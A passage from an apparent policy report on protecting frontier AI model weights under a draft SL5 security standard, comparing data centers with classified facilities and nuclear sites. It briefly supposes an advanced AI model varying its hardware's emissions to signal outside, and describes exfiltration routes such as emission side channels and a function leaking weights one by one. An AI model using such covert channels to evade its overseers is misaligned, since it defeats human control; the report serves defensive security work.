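Developers also have to choose these locations early. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and hardware procurement. The project aims to let US developers switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so, according to the SL5 Task Force's web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A developer could do this only at facilities that already had the necessary walls, shielding and equipment. It would have to pay for each facility before knowing whether it would need SL5, which is a reason to prepare only a few.

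Another rule in the draft could make it hard to connect distant sites. All network traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves a Red Zone has to run through a protected distribution system, which means hardened conduit and cables with alarms. The draft requires this even for encrypted traffic, while government rules for classified facilities require it only for unencrypted traffic. A developer can install such a conduit between two buildings on one campus, but a literal reading would also require one along the whole distance between campuses hundreds of kilometers apart. The draft's overview describes these systems as a measure for nearby connections, so the rule may not be meant to apply over such distances. Its reach depends largely on whether data still counts as enclave traffic after it passes into the wider SL5 Network. A future version could settle this, and the choice would largely determine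 whether staff at one site can use a model at another.

The draft also reduces the need for sites by excluding public services. The public cannot reach any component of the SL5 Network, so a developer cannot offer a model in a Weight Enclave to customers over the internet. RAND's 2024 benchmark, by contrast, allows public services through its sealed devices. A developer following the draft would use its most sensitive model internally and sell access to models it considers less dangerous. It would need enough sites for its own research, but no sites near customers to serve the sensitive model.

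The ban on direct links between enclaves may change if new evidence emerges, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for such evidence. They say they do not know whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a top state, even with several certified encryption devices in a row. If such links prove safe, enclaves at different sites could exchange large amounts of data. Otherwise, the rule on physical media could make training across distant data centers impractical.

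The task force does not appear to have resolved the question since March. An unofficial online copy of the standard, credited to the SL5 Task Force (2026), records an update on June 4, 2026, but is still labeled version 0.1. It keeps the one-facility rule for each enclave and the ban on direct links, and still lists the security of long-distance connections as an open question.

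## How do governments protect secrets that many sites must use?

The US government keeps some of its most sensitive secrets at thousands of sites and others at only a few. Intelligence reports go wherever officials, soldiers and contractors have to read them, as long as the room meets a common standard. But after 2001, the Department of Energy (DOE) planned to hold weapons-usable nuclear material at fewer sites because guarding each one had become so expensive. The number of sites depends on who has to handle the secret and how much a thief gains from a single theft.

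### Building a SCIF

US intelligence agencies call their most sensitive material sensitive compartmented information. Staff work with it in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which can be a room, a vault or an entire building, according to the Federation of American Scientists' note *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities*. In 2010, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set uniform rules for all SCIFs in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, partly so that agencies could use each other's SCIFs.

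ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) counts a SCIF's ceiling and floor as part of its perimeter, along with the walls, doors and windows. Builders must permanently attach the walls, floor and ceiling to one another, so a wall cannot stop at a false ceiling and leave a gap above it. The perimeter must also be built so that breaking through it leaves visible damage.

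Sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) are built mostly from ordinary materials. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) suggests a standard wall of three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound-absorbing fill. If staff leave secrets out overnight and the SCIF has no outer layer of security, the wall also needs steel mesh or plywood. Bars or a grille must cover most duct openings larger than 96 square inches. In its rules for SCIFs abroad, the center relies on these reinforced walls to resist forced entry for five minutes.

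Walls like these only delay an intruder, so guards have to arrive quickly. An intrusion detection system must detect attempted as well as actual entry, and how long guards have to respond depends on how the secrets are stored. In closed storage, where staff lock everything in approved safes, guards have 15 minutes. In open storage they have five minutes, or 15 if the SCIF has "security in depth", which means at least one further layer of protection, such as a fenced compound with a controlled gate. A data center that holds weights is closer to open storage, because its chips need the weights loaded around the clock.

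TEMPEST is the name for countermeasures against the radio, electrical and acoustic signals that leak from equipment. Under the 2021 specification, a certified specialist reviews the plans and orders shielding only where signals would still be too strong at the edge of the area the owner can inspect around the SCIF.

An accrediting official oversees each SCIF project from the planning stage and approves the design concept, the construction security plan and the final design before work starts. As a rule, US companies do the work with US citizens or permanent residents. Accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025). Once one intelligence agency has accredited a SCIF without waivers, all the others must accept it. Officials also enter each SCIF in a central repository, and ODNI's *ICS 705-2* gives them 30 days to report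 the result of a re-accreditation.

Thiergart and colleagues base the physical rules of the draft SL5 standard on ICD 705, but they make the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority. A developer could therefore approve its own rooms without needing approval from an outside official like the one who can refuse to accredit a SCIF.

ICD 705 doesn't limit the number of SCIFs, but a stricter standard can still reduce it. Stolley and colleagues reported that a 2025 update required so much more shielding that many existing SCIFs, perhaps most, would need a complete rebuild. Fisher (2026), a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, writes in *Modernizing the Secure Area* that a January 2025 memo gave SCIFs until the end of 2028 to comply, and that most companies spent much of 2025 deciding which of their secure areas were critical. But the property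 firm Cushman & Wakefield reports that a memo of May 4, 2026 removed the planning mechanism behind the 2028 timeline, and that the 2021 specification remains the baseline.

### Compartments and need to know

A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but the person must also need it for their work. Governments enforce this need-to-know rule for the most sensitive information by dividing it into compartments, each with its own list of approved people.

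The National Counterintelligence and Security Center describes three kinds of compartmented area inside a SCIF. The first is only for viewing and processing information at approved workstations, which sometimes have privacy screens to stop colleagues from reading over someone's shoulder. The second is for discussing the program without being heard outside. The third stores the program's documents and drives, and has the strictest rules. Everyone with free access must be approved for every compartment held there. Visitors must be watched constantly, and anything they are not cleared for must be locked away.

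These areas don't need their own alarms or combination locks because the SCIF around them provides that protection. An agency can therefore run one compartment at many sites, or many compartments in one building. ICD 705 also separates use from storage. Staff can handle sensitive material in a "secure working area" during the day, but must destroy it or return it to a SCIF or vault before leaving the area empty. The draft SL5 standard similarly lets researchers use a model from an office that holds no copy of its weights.

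### Thousands of rooms on shared networks

Nobody outside government knows exactly how many SCIFs exist. FAS and Foerschler, an engineer, both put the worldwide total "in the thousands". Foerschler lists government buildings, military installations, embassies and contractors' offices among their locations, and the specification has chapters on SCIFs aboard aircraft, ships and submarines. Fisher puts the number of secure areas in the private sector alone at over ten thousand, but that includes rooms for less sensitive defense work, which are not SCIFs.

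According to official counts from the late 2010s, about four million people were eligible for access to US classified information, more than a million of them at the top-secret level. Under the need-to-know rule, each of them may see only a small part of that information.

Classified networks connect these places. The Pentagon's SIPRNet carries information up to the secret level, and JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. An encryptor at the edge of each site scrambles traffic before it leaves, and a matching device at the other end restores it, so anyone who taps the line collects only scrambled data. The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies the encryptors, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) details the role of the agency's director as National Manager for national security systems.

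Commercial cloud companies now run data centers for classified work too. Amazon opened a cloud region for top-secret work in 2014 and a second, more than 1,000 miles away, in 2021. Each region is a group of data centers, so even the most sensitive commercial cloud service is spread across several buildings in different parts of the country.

The draft SL5 standard leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a top state attacker. The US government trusts certified encryptors to protect top-secret traffic every day. This suggests that it is confident in them, but it doesn't prove that they work, because intelligence agencies rarely publish their failures.

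Governments can also tolerate leaks that an AI developer could not. Suppose a government has 10,000 secure rooms, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a serious leak in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The government can accept this because it divides its secrets into compartments, so a leak from one room normally exposes only a small part of them. Compartments cannot limit the loss in this way when every site holds a full copy of a model.

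### Three leaks from inside the walls

Three people who leaked large numbers of US secrets all had clearances and worked at approved sites, so walls and alarms did not stop them.

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, including about 250,000 State Department cables. Manning copied files from SIPRNet onto a disc labeled as music. Press accounts put the text of the cables at about 1.6 gigabytes, a thousandth the size of the example model. The government had opened the cables to more readers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that agencies would share information. After the leak, the State Department cut its cable database off from SIPRNet, and people with a legitimate use for the cables lost access too.

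Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, took many top-secret files in 2013. As a system administrator, he could reach material far outside his duties. Officials later told reporters that the NSA had not yet installed its newest monitoring software in Hawaii because the site's network connection was too slow. A weakness at one site had exposed files from others. In response, the NSA planned to cut the number of its system administrators by about 90% and to require two people for some sensitive tasks.

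Jack Teixeira, an airman who maintained computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects on the chat platform Discord in 2022 and 2023. He did not need this information for his job. Air Force investigators found that colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence unrelated to his work and had not reported all they knew. He photographed printed copies of many of the documents, so a limit on outgoing network traffic would not have stopped him.

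In these cases, the number of people who could open the files mattered more than the number of buildings. If the government had moved every analyst and administrator into one SCIF but left their accounts unchanged, Manning and Snowden could still have copied the same files. Sites did matter in one respect, because uneven monitoring in Hawaii made Snowden's theft easier.

Weights are less exposed to this kind of leak because nobody can photograph 1.6 terabytes of numbers from a screen. But an administrator with Snowden's privileges on the machines that store the weights would be as dangerous as he was, and might need to take only one file.

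### Moving nuclear material to fewer sites

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the material in US nuclear weapons. It applies its strictest security to Category I material, which includes assembled weapons and specified quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. In October 2007, DOE stored this material at ten sites in eight states, according to the US Government Accountability Office report *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007). Many of the stocks dated from the end of the Cold War, when DOE suspended work at weapons plants and made no long-term plans for the material because it expected the work to restart.

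Each of the most sensitive sites needed alarms, fences, hardened buildings or vaults, and a paramilitary guard force with automatic weapons and night vision equipment. After September 2001, DOE repeatedly revised its classified estimate of the size and capabilities of the terrorist force that a site had to resist. GAO found that these revisions greatly increased the cost of protecting the material. DOE's draft plan therefore reduced the ten sites to five: Savannah River in South Carolina, Y-12 in Tennessee, Pantex in Texas, the Nevada Test Site and Idaho.

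DOE predicted that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California would spend $464 million to secure and store its material over eight fiscal years, or $58 million a year. At Hanford in Washington State, which had one remaining Category I storage facility, DOE expected security upgrades and continued storage through 2018 to cost $831 million. It expected to spend about $116 million on securely moving surplus plutonium from Hanford, Livermore and Los Alamos to Savannah River. DOE also planned a plant there to prepare the plutonium for disposal, which would cost $300 million to $500 million to build and $75 million a year to run, although it would have had to dispose of the plutonium eventually wherever it was stored. The Livermore and Hanford figures are forecasts of costs that DOE would avoid by consolidating, so they show why it wanted to consolidate but not how much it saved.

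A site gets most of the savings only if it moves out enough material to fall below Category I. GAO describes a proposal to move about 45 kilograms of uranium-233 to another, unspecified site and keep it for future use. That is a Category I quantity, so the receiving site would have to meet the full security requirements. Similarly, a site with a single copy of the weights would need full security.

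After nearly two years of planning, DOE had drafted two of its eight plans, and consolidation across the weapons complex had not begun. The responsible committee had three chairs in 2005. Its inventory database was typically six to 18 months out of date, and when staff asked the sites directly, they found uranium-233 with no planned disposal method. Federal law barred plutonium shipments to Savannah River until DOE gave Congress a disposal plan. Hanford had also planned to ship some plutonium in a form that Savannah River had no plans to store.

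DOE did complete some of the moves, removing the material from Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico in 2008, Hanford in 2009 and Livermore in 2012. Los Alamos was also on the list for removal in 2007 but still works with plutonium, because the United States makes the plutonium cores of its weapons there. Consolidation went furthest where the material was only in storage or the work could move.

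A count of DOE's own sites also left out places with weaker rules. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes two other sites that stored DOE material under Nuclear Regulatory Commission standards, which POGO considered much lower. POGO estimated that raising security would cost $180 million at each site. An AI developer could similarly overlook a cloud partner's copy of the weights.

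### The intrusion at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex, one of the five sites in DOE's draft plan, processes and stores weapons uranium. Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached its uranium storage building. They defaced the building and beat it with a hammer but did not get inside. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the most secure facilities in the country, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

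The alarms worked, but security staff failed to respond properly. One officer inside the building silenced an alarm without looking out. Another pointed a camera at the area but did not notice the intruders in the picture. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance workers. A fixed camera covering the spot had been out of service for about six months, and managers had let repairs pile up because they expected patrols to make up for broken equipment. Separate contractors were responsible for the guards and the security equipment.

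Money was part of the problem even at a site with such a large budget. The guard contractor, facing a cut in security funding, had stopped nightly patrols inside buildings and planned to eliminate 70 jobs. Some officials told the inspector general that DOE had left out another barrier around the storage building to save money. But POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* cites an inspector general's finding that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on better physical security without developing the required method for managing its systems together.

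Favorable reports had hidden these weaknesses. Site officials based their quarterly reports on the contractors' self-assessments, and a review of the alarm system two months before the break-in had found it highly likely to detect intruders. The DOE Office of Inspector General later reported that, after the break-in, a federal inspector found a copy of a guard test in a patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it. If the draft SL5 standard lets developers accredit their own sites, it will need some protection against misleading self-assessments.

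The case weakens the assumption that money saved by closing sites leads to better protection at those that remain. It doesn't show that ten sites would have been safer than five, since DOE would have had more guard forces to supervise. DOE also temporarily suspended nuclear operations at Y-12 (Oak Ridge Today 2012). When a few sites do all the work, even an intrusion without theft can interrupt much of it.

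### Which comparison fits weights?

| | Intelligence documents | Weapons-usable nuclear material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a theft | A thief can leave the original in place | The stock is smaller | A thief can leave the original in place |
| Loss from one theft | Usually part of what the agency knows | The quantity taken | The whole model |
| Who must have direct contact | Everyone who reads them | Staff who store or process it | Machines that train or run the model, and some engineers |
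| Main obstacle to fewer sites | Readers lose access | Transport, legal limits and work tied to a site | Chips and power spread over many sites |

Documents have to spread because people must read them to use them, but a model's users need only its answers. In this respect weights resemble nuclear material, which benefits many people who never handle it. The comparison also applies to costs. ENR, a construction magazine, quotes a staff member who said that building inside the fence of a Category I nuclear facility costs four to six times as much as building outside it. That is a reason to put inside the fence only what has to be there.

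But the comparison makes weights look easier to guard than they are. A nuclear site can discover a theft of uranium by measuring what remains, but a thief can copy weights without removing anything. Developers also keep saving new copies as checkpoints during training, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that existing security standards do not sufficiently cover checkpoint systems. Developers therefore have to guard against theft largely by controlling copying and outgoing data.

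How well the nuclear comparison fits also depends on how the developer uses the model. A model that a company uses mainly for its own research can stay at a few sites, much as stored plutonium can. If the company needs chips at ten campuses to train it, or at fifty to serve customers, all those sites need the weights, as Los Alamos needs plutonium. Research knowledge is closer to intelligence documents, because engineers have to read it to use it. Consolidating data centers would do little to protect a training method that hundreds of engineers already know, so compartments are a more useful precedent for protecting it.

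## Can a gigawatt data center be built and run like a classified facility?

A developer could probably build and run part of an AI campus like a classified facility, but no developer is publicly known to have done this with an entire gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) campus. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation. Most of the necessary measures are already used in SCIFs (secure facilities for handling classified intelligence). But at an AI campus, hundreds of megawatts must pass through the shielding, and nearly all of that power must leave as heat. Builders also keep adding halls beside those already in use, and technicians have to deal with failed equipment every day.

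### How an AI campus differs from a SCIF

The largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a database based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, ranks Colossus 2 behind New Carlisle because it uses an older figure of 946 megawatts. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

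New Carlisle covers 1,200 acres, as DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports. Its 30 planned buildings will have two and a half times the floor space of the Empire State Building, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. The table compares such campuses with a SCIF in an office. The Abilene figures come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, except for the number of racks, which is based on an assumed 72 chips per rack.

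| | Office SCIF | AI campus |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | One room to one building | 6.9 million square feet planned at New Carlisle |
| Power | Enough for lights, air conditioning and office computers | 103 megawatts for computing in each of Abilene's eight buildings |
| Cooling | Air ducts | Chillers outside Abilene's buildings |
| AI chips | Few or none | About 50,000 in Abilene's first building |
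| Companies involved | Often one agency or contractor | Separate chip owner, site developer and AI developer at Abilene |
| Deliveries | Occasional | About 700 racks in three months for Abilene's first building |

At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them, and Crusoe develops the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Microsoft has partnered with Crusoe on a 900-megawatt site next door. Under the draft SL5 standard, an AI developer could accredit such a campus itself, but it would be approving buildings and equipment that belong to other companies.

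### Power, heat and radio signals

A metal enclosure contains radio signals only if its openings are much smaller than the signals' wavelength. At 10 gigahertz, the highest frequency in the draft's specification for shielded racks, the wavelength is three centimeters. Builders can divide a large opening into narrow metal channels that let air through but block the signals, and they can fit filters to power cables. Such shielding is an established trade. WBDG (2026), an online library of federal building specifications, lists a new unified specification, dated May 2026, for radio-frequency shielding of fixed facilities.

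An AI campus is unusual in how much power has to pass through the shield. At 480 volts, a common US supply voltage for heavy equipment, 103 megawatts is about 124,000 amperes in each of three phases, and filters would have to carry all of it. At 34,500 volts, the current is only about 1,700 amperes per phase, but the transformers have to be inside the shielding.

Nearly all of this power becomes heat. To remove 103 megawatts with water that warms by 10°C, pumps have to move about 2.5 tonnes of water per second. If the water flows at three meters per second, the incoming pipes need a combined cross-section of about 0.8 square meters, and so do the outgoing pipes. Most duct openings in a SCIF need bars if they are larger than 96 square inches, and 0.8 square meters is about 13 times that.

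Cooling with air would require far larger openings than cooling with water, because water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* notes that this campus, like many of Amazon's, has no external cooling equipment, so it probably relies largely on outside air. Such a campus would be harder to shield than one with closed water pipes.

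### Shielding the building or the racks

Thiergart and colleagues require both a shielded Red Zone and shielded racks for machines that process the most sensitive models. The shielding around the Red Zone stops signals from leaving the building. The racks provide a second barrier and shield machines inside the building from one another. They specify 100 decibels of attenuation for the racks, which reduces a signal's power to one ten-billionth, but they have not decided whether racks need that much or how strictly to classify the zones around them.

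Shielding only the racks would take much less material than shielding the whole building. New Carlisle's planned buildings average 230,000 square feet. A square, single-story building of that size with 30-foot walls has a surface area of about 520,000 square feet, including the floor. If it held 50,000 chips in 700 racks, each 0.6 meters wide, 1.1 deep and 2.2 high, the racks would have a combined surface area of about 66,000 square feet, an eighth of the building's.

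However, each of those 700 enclosures needs its own power filters, cooling connections, cable openings and door. Technicians open the doors for repairs, and a seal that wears out or closes badly lets signals escape. A building has fewer openings to inspect, although they are much larger. Shielded racks also don't shield equipment outside them, such as staff consoles.

The savings are largest when only some racks hold weights. A rack of 72 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold up to eight copies of the example model, so a developer with a small group of internal users might need to shield only a few racks. But in a training run that uses the whole campus, nearly every rack holds part of the weights.

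Leaking signals are a poor way to steal the weights themselves, because at one bit per second the example model would take about 400,000 years to leak. But at that rate a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a little over four minutes, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt them. Shielding therefore matters most around the equipment that handles keys. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attacks that measure its emissions, but notes that proprietary designs make this hard for independent researchers to check. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to communicate with the outside.

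Commercial practice offers little guidance. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, data center standards outside classified settings rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions that could leak information.

### Construction beside working machines

Officials accredit a SCIF before anyone brings secrets into it, but AI companies start using each data center building as soon as it is ready. At Abilene, workers began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the first building was fully operational in late September 2025. The last two of the eight followed around November 2026, so computers were running for more than a year on a campus where crews were still building. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI's satellite timeline shows two more buildings under roof and land cleared for another 14 when the campus already had 910 megawatts in operation.

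Vetting cannot remove the risk from a large workforce. Suppose, for illustration, 5,000 people work on a campus and one in a thousand still works for a foreign intelligence service after vetting. The chance that at least one such person is on the campus is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A developer therefore has to both limit each worker's access and inspect the work before closing the walls.

The draft's zones make this easier. Crews that pour foundations for the next building can stay in a Black Zone, with no network path to anything sensitive. The developer can reserve its strictest vetting for the people who install shielding, cables and locks inside the Red Zones. This works only if each finished building has its own guarded boundary, because the campus fence encloses the builders too.

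### Inspecting the hardware

A spy among the builders can tamper with one campus, but a supplier can tamper with equipment before it reaches any campus. The volume of deliveries makes such tampering hard to catch. Delivering 700 racks to Abilene's first building in three months means nearly eight a day.

Thiergart and colleagues call for checks on a sample of AI chips before a developer accepts them, mainly to confirm that their security features work. They also require critical components to be physically inspected before first use and periodically afterward, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They do not say how many of a campus's components count as critical.

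Inspecting a sample of parts can reveal widespread tampering but is likely to miss a few altered parts. Suppose inspectors examine 500 of 50,000 chips and recognize every altered chip they examine. If a supplier has altered 500 chips, the inspectors have about a 99% chance of finding at least one. If it has altered only five, the chance is about 5%. A state that wants just one way into a building has good reason to alter only a few chips, so a developer also has to control the route from factory to campus or make sure that one altered chip cannot send much data out.

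Buyers also have limited power over their suppliers, because few companies make the specialized equipment. IAPS finds that AI data centers depend on some components from China and recommends that governments map these dependencies and move production elsewhere. US agencies have begun to ban some foreign-made data center equipment, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's client alert. A ban removes some known risks, but a spy can still work in a trusted supplier's factory.

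### Control systems and outside vendors

A campus needs computers to run its chillers, generators, batteries and fire suppression. The companies that supply this equipment often want remote access to monitor and repair it. Since the SL5 Network has no outside connections, a developer must either bring the control systems inside that network and have vendors' technicians come in person under escort, or leave them in a Black Zone and let vendors connect remotely.

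Leaving the control systems outside keeps vendors away from the weights, but an attacker who took over the chillers could still stop the machines. Software inside could also leak information by raising and lowering its power use in a pattern that anyone reading the electricity or cooling data outside could decode. This channel would be far too slow for weights but fast enough for cryptographic keys. Thiergart and colleagues list how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression as an open question.

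Each server has its own control system, a small processor that lets administrators restart the server or change its firmware remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an attacker who takes over these processors can spread across a whole cluster. It recommends isolating the network these processors use and treating it as one of the most sensitive on the site.

The US government has not yet filled these gaps. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, covers the computing environment but leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to related work.

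### Repairs under escort

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 model lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or about 7.8 a day. At the same rate, 500,000 chips would have about 237 a day, or one every six minutes. The rate today could be higher or lower, because Abilene's chips are a generation newer and more densely packed, and operators have had two years to improve their methods.

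Staff can fix many faults from a console, but suppose that all 237 interruptions require a visit. The draft requires at least two people with the highest clearance to be in a Red Zone at all times. Anyone else, including a vendor's technician, needs a continuous escort, and staff must log everything the visitor does. The table shows how many people the visits would occupy, assuming 40-hour weeks and a separate team for each visit.

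| Who attends each repair | One hour per visit | Four hours per visit |
|---|---|---|
| One technician, no special rules | 41 | 166 |
| Two cleared technicians | 83 | 332 |
| Two cleared staff and a vendor's technician | 124 | 498 |

Epoch AI puts the cost of the Abilene campus at $31.2 billion, so a few hundred more salaries would hardly affect the budget. Finding that many people who can pass the vetting is harder than paying them, and each one is another potential insider with regular access to the machines.

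A developer can reduce the number of visits by letting failures accumulate and having technicians repair many machines at once. If each fault disables a server with eight chips and technicians come once a week, about 13,000 of the 500,000 chips (2.7%) would be idle just before each visit. Batching repairs works less well if a single fault disables a whole rack, because 72 chips would then be idle until the next visit instead of eight.

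During repairs, staff also have to give each replacement part the same inspection as the original equipment and make sure that any broken part leaving the building contains no weights or keys.

### What it would cost

Nevo's estimate that full-scale SL5 facilities would take tens of billions of dollars is of little use for judging the extra cost of security, since ordinary campuses already cost that much. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene and New Carlisle work out at about $38 million per megawatt of computing power. *AI data center economics* (Gerber, 2026), a presentation on Sandia National Laboratories' website, gives the industry's claimed cost as $59 million per megawatt: $19 million for the data center and a power plant, $30 million for AI chips and $10 million for other equipment.

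The trade press has reported that building inside a high-security nuclear fence costs four to six times as much as building outside it. As a rough upper estimate, applying that multiple to Gerber's $19 million per megawatt would raise the price of a gigawatt campus from $59 billion to $116–154 billion. A 100-megawatt core would cost an extra $5.7–9.5 billion. The true premium is probably lower, because a power plant could stay outside the fence and a nuclear building has safety requirements that a data center lacks. However, the estimate leaves out shielded racks and hardware inspection.

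Delay could cost as much as construction. Gerber cites claimed revenue of $15 million to $30 million per megawatt a year, so each month's delay to a gigawatt campus would cost $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion in sales. If accreditation took 12 to 18 months, as it typically does for a SCIF, and began only after construction, a developer would lose $15 billion to $45 billion in revenue. Much of the review could take place during construction, however. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's construction times range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate how long an SL5 campus would take to build.

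### The case against retrofitting

IAPS argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some are impossible to add later. For example, the shielding around a Red Zone has to be continuous under the floor as well as in the walls and roof. To add it to a finished hall, a contractor would first have to empty the hall, which might hold 700 racks with their pipes and cables, and the developer would lose the use of those chips in the meantime. Thiergart and colleagues likewise write that developers cannot retrofit the capabilities in their draft at short notice.

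Some parts of a data center are easier to change than others. Developers replace chips every few years, and they could install shielded racks at the same time if the cooling and power connections allow it. They can also add fences, guards and entry checks while a building stays in use. Nevo proposes a government study that would assess existing public and commercial facilities for conversion and draw up requirements for new ones.

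Meanwhile, developers are building more unshielded data centers. Epoch AI's database covers 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest are going from empty land to operation in under two years. A developer that waits to shield its data centers until a model is dangerous enough to need SL5 may by then own many gigawatts of capacity that it cannot use for that model.

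### One large site, several smaller ones or a secure core

A large site is cheaper to guard than several small ones with the same total area because its boundary is shorter. A square campus of 1,200 acres has a boundary of about 8.8 kilometers, while ten equal square sites covering the same area have about 28 kilometers between them. Shielding, inspections and repairs cost about the same either way. However, a large campus puts more people and more construction inside one fence, whereas the builders at a single-building site can leave before the weights arrive.

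The draft limits each Weight Enclave to one facility but does not define whether several buildings can count as one, so the rule may prevent a training run from using a whole campus. If each building is its own facility, a training run at Abilene could use only 103 megawatts, an eighth of the campus total. If the campus is one facility, an enclave can extend across all eight buildings, though any traffic that leaves a Red Zone still needs hardened conduit. Epoch AI's database can count buildings nearly 10 kilometers apart as one data center, so it does not provide a clear definition either.

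A developer could avoid much of this difficulty with a secure core, building one hall or one building to the full standard and running the rest of the campus normally. By the memory calculation used for the example model, 50,000 chips could hold more than 5,000 replicas, though fewer in practice because users' requests also take up memory. That would be ample for a company's own researchers. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's first building cost $3.9 billion, including chips, so even a large security premium would be small compared with the cost of the campus.

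Nevo recommends starting on a similar scale, with small government-backed pilots that run models but do not do pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. These sites would be used to test equipment, train staff and, in an emergency, house models found after training to need the highest protection. A pilot could also be built apart from an ordinary campus so that the two would not share power, cooling or contractors, but it would then need its own guards and supplies.

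A small core, wherever it stands, doesn't protect the weights while the developer trains the model on the ordinary part of the campus. Training takes months, and a top-priority operation could penetrate those buildings and copy a checkpoint before the finished model moves into the core. The developer could run only the later stages of training inside the core, which would protect whatever abilities those stages add. To protect the abilities the model gains in pretraining, it would have to build the pretraining halls to the same standard.

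## How few people could have access to the weights?

Some of a developer's staff have to work with its models, however well it builds its data centers. The specialists RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some strongly asserted that the weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts this number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND does not say how many specialists took each side.

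The two camps may disagree less than they seem to, because "access" can mean several things. A developer could let about 20 people copy the weights while thousands of their colleagues use the model through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. RAND expects narrower interfaces like this to ease much of the conflict between security and productivity.

### Four kinds of access

Someone who can read the weights can copy them from the file or from the memory of the chips that hold them. Someone who can only run code alongside the weights may be able to copy them indirectly. RAND gives the example of a harmless-looking function that returns a single weight by its position. Called a million times per second, it would return all 1.6 trillion weights of the example model in less than 19 days. People who query the model receive only its answers. People who enter the room may have no account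 on any machine, but they can attach a device or remove a drive.

| Kind of access | Who needs it | RAND's suggestion for SL3 | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Engineers who study or move them | 50 people on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies | Only approved software, inside a Weight Enclave |
| Running code beside them | Researchers testing new methods | 100 people, with capped output | Only tested and signed code |
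| Querying the model | Most staff, and customers of a public service | No fixed number | Staff on the SL5 Network |
| Entering the room | Technicians and guards | No fixed number | Pairs of people with the highest clearance |

RAND's three caps allow a total of 170 people if the lists don't overlap, or 100 if everyone on the shorter lists is also on the longest. Both totals are well above the low tens, but the cap on people who can make copies is not.

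An accurate count also includes the engineers who maintain the software that guards the weights, since they could change it to allow copying. RAND therefore applies the same controls to changes to this software as to access to the weights. If a developer lets 20 people copy the weights and 300 others edit the software that guards them, it has to trust all 320.

### How the risk grows with the number of people

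The formula for the chance of a breach at one or more sites also applies to people with access. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance per year of giving the weights to a thief, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 4.9%. With 2,000, it is 86.5%. For the group of 2,000 to be as safe as the group of 50, each person's yearly risk would have to be 0.0025%, a fortieth as high. The 0.1% is an illustration, because nobody has measured the real risk.

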